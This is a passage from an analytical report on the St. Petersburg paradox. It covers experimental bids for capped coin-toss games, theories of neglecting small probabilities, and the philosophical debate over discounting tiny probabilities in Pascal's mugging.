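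Buffon had suggested that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the highest acceptable price falls to 2.57 euros at a cap of 32, but still rises to 4 euros at a cap of 1,024. The psychologist Lola Lopes proposed a variant that does give equal bids, in which people may refuse any price that makes a loss too likely. At a price of 2 euros, only the smallest prize brings a loss, and the probability of losing is one half. At any higher price, it is at least three quarters. Someone who tolerates no more than an even chance of losing will therefore pay up to 2 euros, whatever the cap.

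### The typical game

In 1983 Michel Treisman suggested that people estimate how long the game will last and value it at the prize for a game of that length. The expected number of tosses is two, and heads on the second toss pays 2 coins. This "expectancy heuristic" gives practically the same price at every cap, and Neugebauer rejected it because the bids he collected rose between the lower caps. It fits the bids well at the highest caps, where the Granada medians were close to 2 euros.

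Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, proposed the closely related explanation that people base their bids on the median prize, which lies between 1 and 2 dollars at any cap. They gave 20 students at Duke University 5 or 10 dollars, waited a week so that the money would feel like the students' own, and then asked for bids on the uncapped game. A student whose bid exceeded a randomly drawn price bought the game at that price. The median bid was 1.75 dollars, and in a hypothetical version with 220 people it was 1.50 dollars.

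Respondents also made hypothetical bids for games capped at 8, 32, 256, 1,024 and 32,768 dollars. The typical bid was 1.50 or 2 dollars for every cap, and bids did not differ significantly between any two caps, although the expected value rose from 2.50 dollars at the lowest cap to 8.50 dollars at the highest.

These bids are as flat as Neugebauer's, but they make it harder to infer a threshold from flatness. Raising the cap from 8 to 32 gives the player a 1/16 chance of winning more than 8 dollars. If equal bids meant that people treat the additional prizes as impossible, these respondents would have treated a chance of 1/16 as impossible, which is hard to believe. More likely, many of them priced a typical game without considering the large prizes. However, the median cannot explain the step that Neugebauer found between 16 and 32.

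Hayden and Platt also multiplied every prize by the same factor, and bids changed in proportion. They count this against diminishing utility, but logarithmic utility of the prize alone also predicts proportional bids. In another test, respondents who could play 10, 100 or 1,000 times offered more per game. This result fits both the median explanation and neglect of small probabilities. The median of the average payoff grows with the number of games, and a prize with a probability of 1/128 is almost certain to turn up at least once in 1,000 games.

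Of the respondents' 254 comments, 41% referred to the chance of a particular outcome, while only about 3% mentioned the declining worth of money and about 3% mentioned doubts about payment. One person offered 8 dollars because there was a 12.5% chance of at least breaking even. This bid was not the median, but the reasoning resembles Nicolas Bernoulli's description of people who consider the chances and ignore the millions they could win.

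The table sets the predictions beside the Granada bids. All amounts are in euros, and the predictions are not Neugebauer's own calculations.

| | Cap 16 | Cap 32 | Cap 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3.00 | 3.50 | 6.00 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth of 1,000 | 2.99 | 3.48 | 5.49 |
| Losses weigh double | 2.29 | 2.57 | 4.00 |
| Square-root utility of the prize | 2.34 | 2.50 | 2.84 |
| Logarithmic utility of the prize | 1.92 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
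| Expectancy heuristic | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Limit of 32 on utility or funds, or pooled small chances | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Granada, median bid | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Granada, average bid | 1.44 | 2.06 | 2.12 |

No theory matches both the level and the shape of the bids. Pooled neglect has the right shape for the averages, a step of half a euro and then no further change, but the prices it predicts are well over a euro too high. Neugebauer accepts that risk aversion or loss aversion must account for the gap. Logarithmic utility of the prize and the expectancy heuristic come close to the bids at the higher caps but do not predict the step.

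### Weighted probabilities

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces each probability with a decision weight. It overweights small probabilities, which by itself makes the paradox worse. But in an earlier stage, called editing, people simplify the gamble and discard extremely unlikely outcomes. The discarded prizes receive no weight, so the price is finite. The original theory thus solves the paradox with essentially Nicolas Bernoulli's idea.

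Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 successor, has a continuous weighting function and no stage at which outcomes drop out. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88, and a very small probability p has a weight of roughly p^0.61. One more toss doubles the prize, which multiplies its value by about 1.84, and halves the probability, which multiplies its weight by about 0.66. The product is 1.21, so each toss adds about a fifth more than the one before, and the sum is infinite. In capped games, bids should therefore rise by more with each doubling of the maximum prize. Neugebauer mentions Kim Kaivanto's suggestion that the theory may still fit if people also believe that heads is due after a run of tails.

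The overweighting of small probabilities is also a problem for the idea that people neglect them. Hayden and Platt object that people often exaggerate small chances, and lottery players pay for chances far below 1/32. Cournot thought that even lottery players would not bet on chances below some limit. He reported that the French lottery had withdrawn a prize with odds of one in 44 million because too few people bet on it. He also proposed splitting the St. Petersburg game into separate tickets, each of which pays only if the game ends on one particular toss, and he expected that nobody would buy the tickets for tosses beyond some point.

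*Ignoring Small Chances*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on Neugebauer's paper, finds neither risk aversion nor a general neglect of chances below 5% a plausible explanation. It suggests that people limit the number of possibilities they analyse. The capped games cannot rule this out, because the sixth prize is always improbable. Bidders may ignore it because its chance is small, or because five prizes are enough to think about. Cournot's tickets would separate these two explanations, because each ticket has a single prize.

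### Fixed prices and a large survey

Cox and colleagues offered capped games at fixed prices instead of asking for bids. In February 2007, they offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine games, capped at one to nine tosses. The prizes were 2, 4, 8 euros and so on, with nothing if heads never came, so a game capped at N tosses had an expected value of N euros. It cost 25 cents less than that. Each participant decided whether to play each game, and the experimenters then carried out one randomly chosen decision for real money.

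Someone who maximizes expected value would accept every game. Participants' acceptance rates, from the shortest game to the longest, were 87, 87, 80, 63, 53, 43, 27, 20 and 17%. Neugebauer's statement that most participants were unwilling to play is true only from the six-toss game on. Overall, they refused 127 of 270 offers.

The point at which the majority switched from buying to refusing fits Nicolas Bernoulli's threshold well, though neither paper makes the comparison. A person who ignores probabilities below 1/32 values every game of five or more tosses at 5 euros, so he buys the five-toss game at 4.75 euros and refuses the six-toss game at 5.75. A person with 1,000 euros and logarithmic utility would refuse only the nine-toss game. However, acceptance declined gradually, with no unusually large drop at the six-toss game. A group of people who dislike risk to different degrees could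 produce the same figures.

Mattalia (2025), in *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution*, asked 1,465 economics and business students in Turin to name hypothetical prices for a game that ended without a prize after seven tails and then for the game without a limit. He concludes that behaviour was similar in the two games and that people treat the very small probabilities as zero. But the average price was 3.08 euros for the limited game and 5.08 euros for the unlimited one, which suggests otherwise. The average was higher for the unlimited game in all four groups of students. If they had ignored every probability below 1/32, both games would have been worth 2.50 euros to them.

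Mattalia reports no medians or significance tests, so a few large offers may account for part of the increase. His students also priced the two games one after the other, which may have raised their offers for the better one.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models for the highest price they would pay to play. Most gave a modest figure for the uncapped game, with a median of 10 or 20 dollars depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. When the rules limited the game to 20 tosses, at least 25 of the 28 named its exact expected value, 21 dollars, so they evidently calculated it when it was finite. The study collected no new data from people.

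### Losses and waiting times

The most direct challenge to neglect comes from a reversed game in *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences* (Cox, Kroll and colleagues, 2018). The study offered 15 students n euros to play a game of up to n tosses in which they could only lose. The first heads cost them 2 euros if it came on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. A game without heads cost nothing. The payment equalled the expected loss. In the nine-toss game, a student received 9 euros and had a 1/512 chance of losing 512. The students had received 10 euros two weeks earlier and had agreed to pay any losses themselves.

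A person who ignores probabilities below 1/32 should like the long games. In the nine-toss game he receives 9 euros and counts only the losses up to 32 euros, which gives an expected loss of 5 euros. But the students' refusals rose from 40% for one toss to 67% for three and tended to keep rising, and no student became more willing to play as the games got longer.

A second experiment replaced money with waiting time in a room without phones or books. Fifty students faced a wait of 10 or 45 minutes. If they played, the experimenters took n minutes off their wait and then added 2, 4, 8 or more minutes, depending on when heads first came up. Refusals again rose with the length of the game. Yet in a separate group, 27 of 36 students preferred the riskier waiting times, so a general dislike of risk does not easily explain the refusals. Cox and colleagues conclude that neither diminishing utility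 nor the perception of small probabilities as zero can explain the paradox.

This conclusion is too strong if applied to Neugebauer's experiments, which concerned people who pay for a chance to win. The students in the reversed game were instead in the banker's position. Neugebauer left the banker's threshold to later work and expected it to differ from the buyer's. He quoted the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it reasonable to ignore the small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but not the small chance of a great disaster.

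Cox and colleagues stress that refusals follow the same pattern for gains and losses, which suggests a common cause. But neglect of small chances would be enough to produce the pattern for gains, because the price of the longer games goes up while their value to someone who ignores those chances stays at 5 euros. Only the refusals in the loss games need a different explanation, and the obvious one is that people do pay attention to improbable large losses.

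The reversed game rules out a threshold that depends on probability alone, at least at the level Neugebauer proposed. If people ignore a 1/64 chance of winning 64 euros but not a 1/64 chance of losing 64 euros, then whether they treat a chance below 1/32 as zero depends on what is at stake.

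## Ignoring tiny probabilities as an answer to Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have revived Nicolas Bernoulli's rule of ignoring tiny probabilities as an answer to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger's incredible promise makes it seem rational to pay him. They are concerned with whether people should follow the rule, rather than whether people actually do, which is what Neugebauer studied. He does not discuss the puzzle, so the comparisons below with his games and bids are this report's.

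### The mugger's arithmetic

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the puzzle in a 2007 blog post. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, his mugger threatened to kill an astronomical number of people. In *Pascal’s mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and offers to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the amount. Pascal still refuses, because he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100.

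The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Before naming a reward, he asks how likely it is that he will deliver whatever he promises, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and he values every further day as much as the first, so his utility has no upper limit. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

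10^18 × 10^-16 − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over his wallet.

If Pascal had given a lower probability, such as 10^-30, the mugger could have promised 10^32 days and left him with the same expected gain. The trick works as long as Pascal assigns the same probability to every promise, however large.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the story of Pascal's mugging. Pascal tells the mugger that his chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day in expectation. The mugger answers that his boss will have 2^x colleagues silently promise the same x days each, so the expected value again grows without limit as x increases. Pascal can switch to a formula that makes the probability fall faster, but then he is choosing his probabilities to get the answer he wants.

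### Setting the probability to zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, accepts that the probability is low and argues that Pascal should treat it as zero, whatever the reward. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolas Bernoulli. His main reason is that people who maximise expected utility in situations like these will very probably, and needlessly, end up "poor and on death's door". Nicholas Smith (2014) had taken the weaker position that rational people may ignore such probabilities but do not have to.

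Kosonen (2022) reports in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that Monton suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks that people may reasonably differ about it. This threshold only just allows Bostrom's Pascal to refuse the mugger. Pascal put the probability that the mugger had magical powers and would keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, a fifth of the threshold. He gave the magical powers alone a probability of 1 in a quadrillion, twice the threshold, so he would have had to pay if he had been sure that a real magician would keep his word.

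The same threshold does little to resolve the original paradox. The fiftieth prize of the coin game has a probability just above 1 in 2 quadrillion, so the first fifty prizes count and the game is worth 25 coins. That is more than the 20 coins that Cramer thought no sensible person would pay. To explain a low price, Monton's rule must therefore be combined with something else, such as the declining value of each extra coin.

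Pruss (2023), in *Is St Petersburg really a paradox of infinity?*, gives another reason to side with Monton. If a chance to play the uncapped game, with prizes in days of fun, has infinite value, it seems worth a decade of torture. But some capped version also has an expected value high enough to outweigh the torture, so the problem does not come from infinity.

A reader of Pruss's blog objected that "twice as valuable" can only mean that a 50% chance of the better thing is worth as much as the other thing for certain. On that definition, nobody can give a prize an enormous utility and also ignore a small chance of winning it. Pruss answered that people see at once that rescuing two drowning people is twice as valuable as rescuing one, but not that a 50% chance of rescuing two is as good as rescuing one for certain. If he is right, value has a meaning independent of probability, which much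 of the case for discounting depends on, and how to weigh the two is an open question.

### The missing euro in Neugebauer's games

Outcome discounting, which separately drops each outcome whose probability is below a threshold, misranks Neugebauer's own games. With a threshold of 1/32, it values the game capped at 64 euros one euro lower than the game capped at 32, even though the 64-euro game is better. This violates dominance, one of the least controversial principles of rational choice.

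Some discounters let the ignored outcomes break ties. This helps when comparing a tiny chance of a prize with no chance at all, which plain outcome discounting treats as equally good. Kosonen notes that it does not help in more complicated cases. Neugebauer's pair is one of these, because the two options differ by one euro and so are not tied.

Adding up the chances first, as Nicolas did when he found a combined probability of 1/32 for all prizes of 32 or more, isn't enough either. Suppose someone ignores the largest prizes if their combined chance is at most 1/32. She values the games capped at 32 and at 64 equally, at 2.50 euros. But the top prize in the game capped at 16 has a chance of 1/16, so she keeps it and values that game at 3 euros. She therefore makes the same mistake one step lower, preferring the game capped at 16 to the one capped at 32.

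Modern tail discounting starts from the same idea. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, place an outcome in the upper tail if the chance of doing at least that well is no greater than the threshold, and define the lower tail similarly. They compare prospects by the expected value of the remaining outcomes and use the tails only to break ties. If one drops whole outcomes, this version also ranks the cap of 16 above the cap of 32. A formula in one of their footnotes avoids the problem by removing exactly the threshold's worth of probability from each end, even if this means splitting an outcome. This removes half of the 1/16 chance of winning 16 euros. Every game with a cap of 16 or more is then worth 2.63 euros, and the tie-breaker ranks the longer games higher.

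Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, keeps the probabilities and reduces the prizes. He finds the lowest value that a prospect exceeds with probability at most half the threshold, and lowers all higher outcomes to that value. He raises the worst outcomes to a floor in the same way. With a threshold of 1/32, the ceiling for the game capped at 64 euros is 32 euros, because the chance of winning more is 1/64. The 1/64 chance of 32 euros and the 1/64 chance of 64 euros become a single 1/32 chance of 32 euros. Neugebauer's footnote merges the small probabilities in the same way, and the two procedures give the same price at every cap.

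The table applies each rule with a threshold of 1/32. All amounts are in euros.

| Rule | Cap 16 | Cap 32 | Cap 64 | Cap 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no threshold | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Drop each prize with a chance below 1/32 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Drop the largest prizes if their combined chance is at most 1/32 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Remove 1/32 of probability from each end (Beckstead and Thomas) | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
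| Lower the largest prizes to a ceiling (Pruss, and Neugebauer's footnote) | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Only the last rule gives a price that rises between the caps of 16 and 32 and then stays level, as the median offer did in the Hanover survey. But the formula of Beckstead and Thomas gives the same pattern if the threshold is lowered to 1/64, with the price rising from 2.82 to 3.08 euros between those caps and then staying level. We therefore cannot tell from the bids whether people ignore the probability of the large prizes or only their size.

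### Small chances that add up

Outcome discounting also has a problem with prospects whose outcomes are all improbable. Pruss describes a lottery that draws a whole number between −1 and some large N and pays that many dollars. The lottery is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, the probability of each result falls below the threshold, so outcome discounting ignores every result and has nothing left to value.

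How one describes a prospect also matters. Beckstead and Thomas point out that one can describe a year of happy life as a single certain outcome or as a trillion slightly different outcomes, each very improbable. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, thinks that anyone who ignores some possibilities cannot avoid this dependence on how one divides them up. Kosonen mentions a possible fix, which is to treat outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. That works for the happy year, but not for Pruss's lottery, in which every result has a different value. Tail discounting and Pruss's ceiling can handle the lottery because they change only its extremes.

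Cibinel (2023) argues that no precise rule for choosing which small chances to ignore will work. Either the rule sometimes lets a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweigh everything else, just as expected utility does, or it leads to cyclic preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He makes the same argument about tail discounting and thresholds that vary with the context.

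It is easy to construct a case in which Pascal should pay the mugger even under tail discounting. Suppose he already holds a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the threshold and whose prize is greater than anything the mugger promises. The ticket fills the upper tail, so the mugger's reward lies just below the tail and counts in full. Pascal should therefore pay.

Kosonen thinks that money pumps may be one of the most challenging problems for discounters. A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive to the victim, that leaves her paying for something she could have kept for free. Suppose a woman ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and prefers a 1 in 500 chance of a million euros to 100 euros in cash. She will receive the gamble only if two coins both land heads. Her chance of the million is now 1 in 2,000, so she ignores it and pays a euro to swap the gamble for 100 euros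 on the same condition. If both coins land heads, the gamble again offers a 1 in 500 chance, and she pays another euro to swap back.

She could avoid the loss by making a plan before the coins land and sticking to it, one of the escapes Kosonen examines. Pruss makes a similar move when he applies the threshold to whole policies instead of single decisions. This also helps with repeated offers. Someone who forever turns down the same small chance of a huge benefit will almost surely miss out, but a policy of accepting has a good chance of success. The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of seat belts. The risk on one 500-mile drive is tiny, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, and a person can decide whether to wear a belt based on that total.

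Policies do not help if the chances are spread over many people. In an example from Kosonen, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. The operators could consider their joint chance instead, but then what each ought to do depends on how many other systems exist, even distant ones that the operator cannot influence.

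### What the alternatives cost

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has an unpalatable consequence. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person's chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10^21.

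Accepting every trade is reckless, and a theory that recommends it also recommends paying the mugger. Such a theory even ranks the slightest chance of an infinite reward above any guaranteed finite reward. Refusing some trade is timid, because it gives up a vastly better reward to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining option is to approve of each trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. This means rejecting transitivity, the principle that whenever one option beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third.

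Discounting is a timid theory, but it allows many reckless trades before it rules one out. Someone who values all years equally and ignores only outcomes with probabilities below Monton's threshold will accept more than 35,000 of the trades. By then her chance of surviving the night is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and she will refuse the next trade however many years the devil adds. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar jump for tail discounting, where improving 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than improving one life with a probability just above it.

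They concede that a vague threshold might make the problem less severe. Discounters can also point out that the other timid theories have problems. If utility has an upper limit, an even chance of 10^10 happy years or one hour of misery can be better than an even chance of 10^80 happy years or two hours of misery. Tail discounting avoids this consequence because it hardly affects even chances.

### The coin and the mugger

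Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg paradox. Richard Jeffrey dismissed the coin game by arguing that anyone who offers it is a liar, since no bank could cover the prizes. But the mugger only needs Pascal to grant that he might be able to pay, and the probability already accounts for Pascal's doubts. The mugging also requires no coin toss or arranged meeting, because anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly making such an offer.

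The first contrast is weaker than it looks, because the uncapped game still has infinite expected value if there is even a slight chance that the banker is honest. But the contrast holds for Neugebauer's capped games, where the organiser could show the money.

Hiller and Hasan's own solution leaves expected utility intact. The mugger draws attention to one remote chance of a great reward, but Pascal may have equally good remote chances of a reward if he keeps his wallet. If so, the remote chances cancel out, and he can decide on ordinary grounds. This solution requires the chances from keeping the wallet to be as good as the mugger's, which someone who ignores tiny probabilities does not need to assume.

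Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks a probability threshold picks out the wrong cases. He compares the mugger with a warlord who, in return for pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. The snow and the mugger's keeping his promise are both extremely unlikely, and if they are equally improbable, a threshold that dismisses one will dismiss the other. Yet Kaczmarek would pay the warlord and refuse the mugger. Snow in Los Angeles fits his understanding of the world, whereas magic would force him to abandon it. He proposes that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that occur only in pictures of the world they scarcely believe.

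### What the bids can contribute

Like the snow, a long run of tails is not outlandish, and the participants knew its probability or could work it out. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* draws a related distinction between low objective chances, as in the St. Petersburg game, and low subjective probabilities, such as Pascal's 10^-16, which is a guess about a stranger. If Neugebauer's participants neglected small chances, these were the kind that Kaczmarek thinks people should take into account.

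The numbers in Pascal's mugging are also far more extreme than those in Neugebauer's study. Pascal's probability is about 300 trillion times smaller than 1/32, and the largest prize in any of Neugebauer's capped games was 10,000 euros. The reversed game, in which students refused small chances of large losses, suggests that the threshold for ignoring a chance doesn't depend on probability alone. People who ignore a chance of 1/64 may therefore not ignore one of 10^-16.

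Even perfect evidence that people ignore small chances would not settle whether they should. Cramer granted in 1728 that most people do, but denied that they should. The evidence could even count against discounting small probabilities. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* reports that defenders of extreme long shots distrust intuitions about small probabilities because people are prone to biases about them. A habit of ignoring a 1/64 chance of 64 euros looks like such a bias, and these defenders could argue that the urge to dismiss the mugger comes from the same habit. Barrett replies that his own conviction grows stronger with reflection. Neugebauer's experiment cannot test that reply because its participants bid quickly in a lecture hall.

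Neugebauer likens the threshold of 1/32 to the 5% significance level in the social sciences and says that other matters require other levels. He does not propose 1/32 as a general rule, which would be absurd. A patient following that rule would disregard a 3% risk of dying in an operation. Even a policy of wearing seat belts would not be worth the trouble, because the lifetime risk of a fatal car crash is 1 in 100.

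He also suspects that ignoring small probabilities has made some disasters more likely. In keeping with Samuelson's contrast between a chance dollar and a great disaster, he concludes that it is prudent to insure against rare, high-impact events but rational not to bet any significant amount on them.

This advice would protect Pascal from Bostrom's mugger, who offers a gain, at least if the money in his wallet is a significant amount. It gives less protection against Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens a disaster. The victim could see his money as a cheap insurance premium against an enormous loss, so to refuse, he would need a probability threshold for losses as well.
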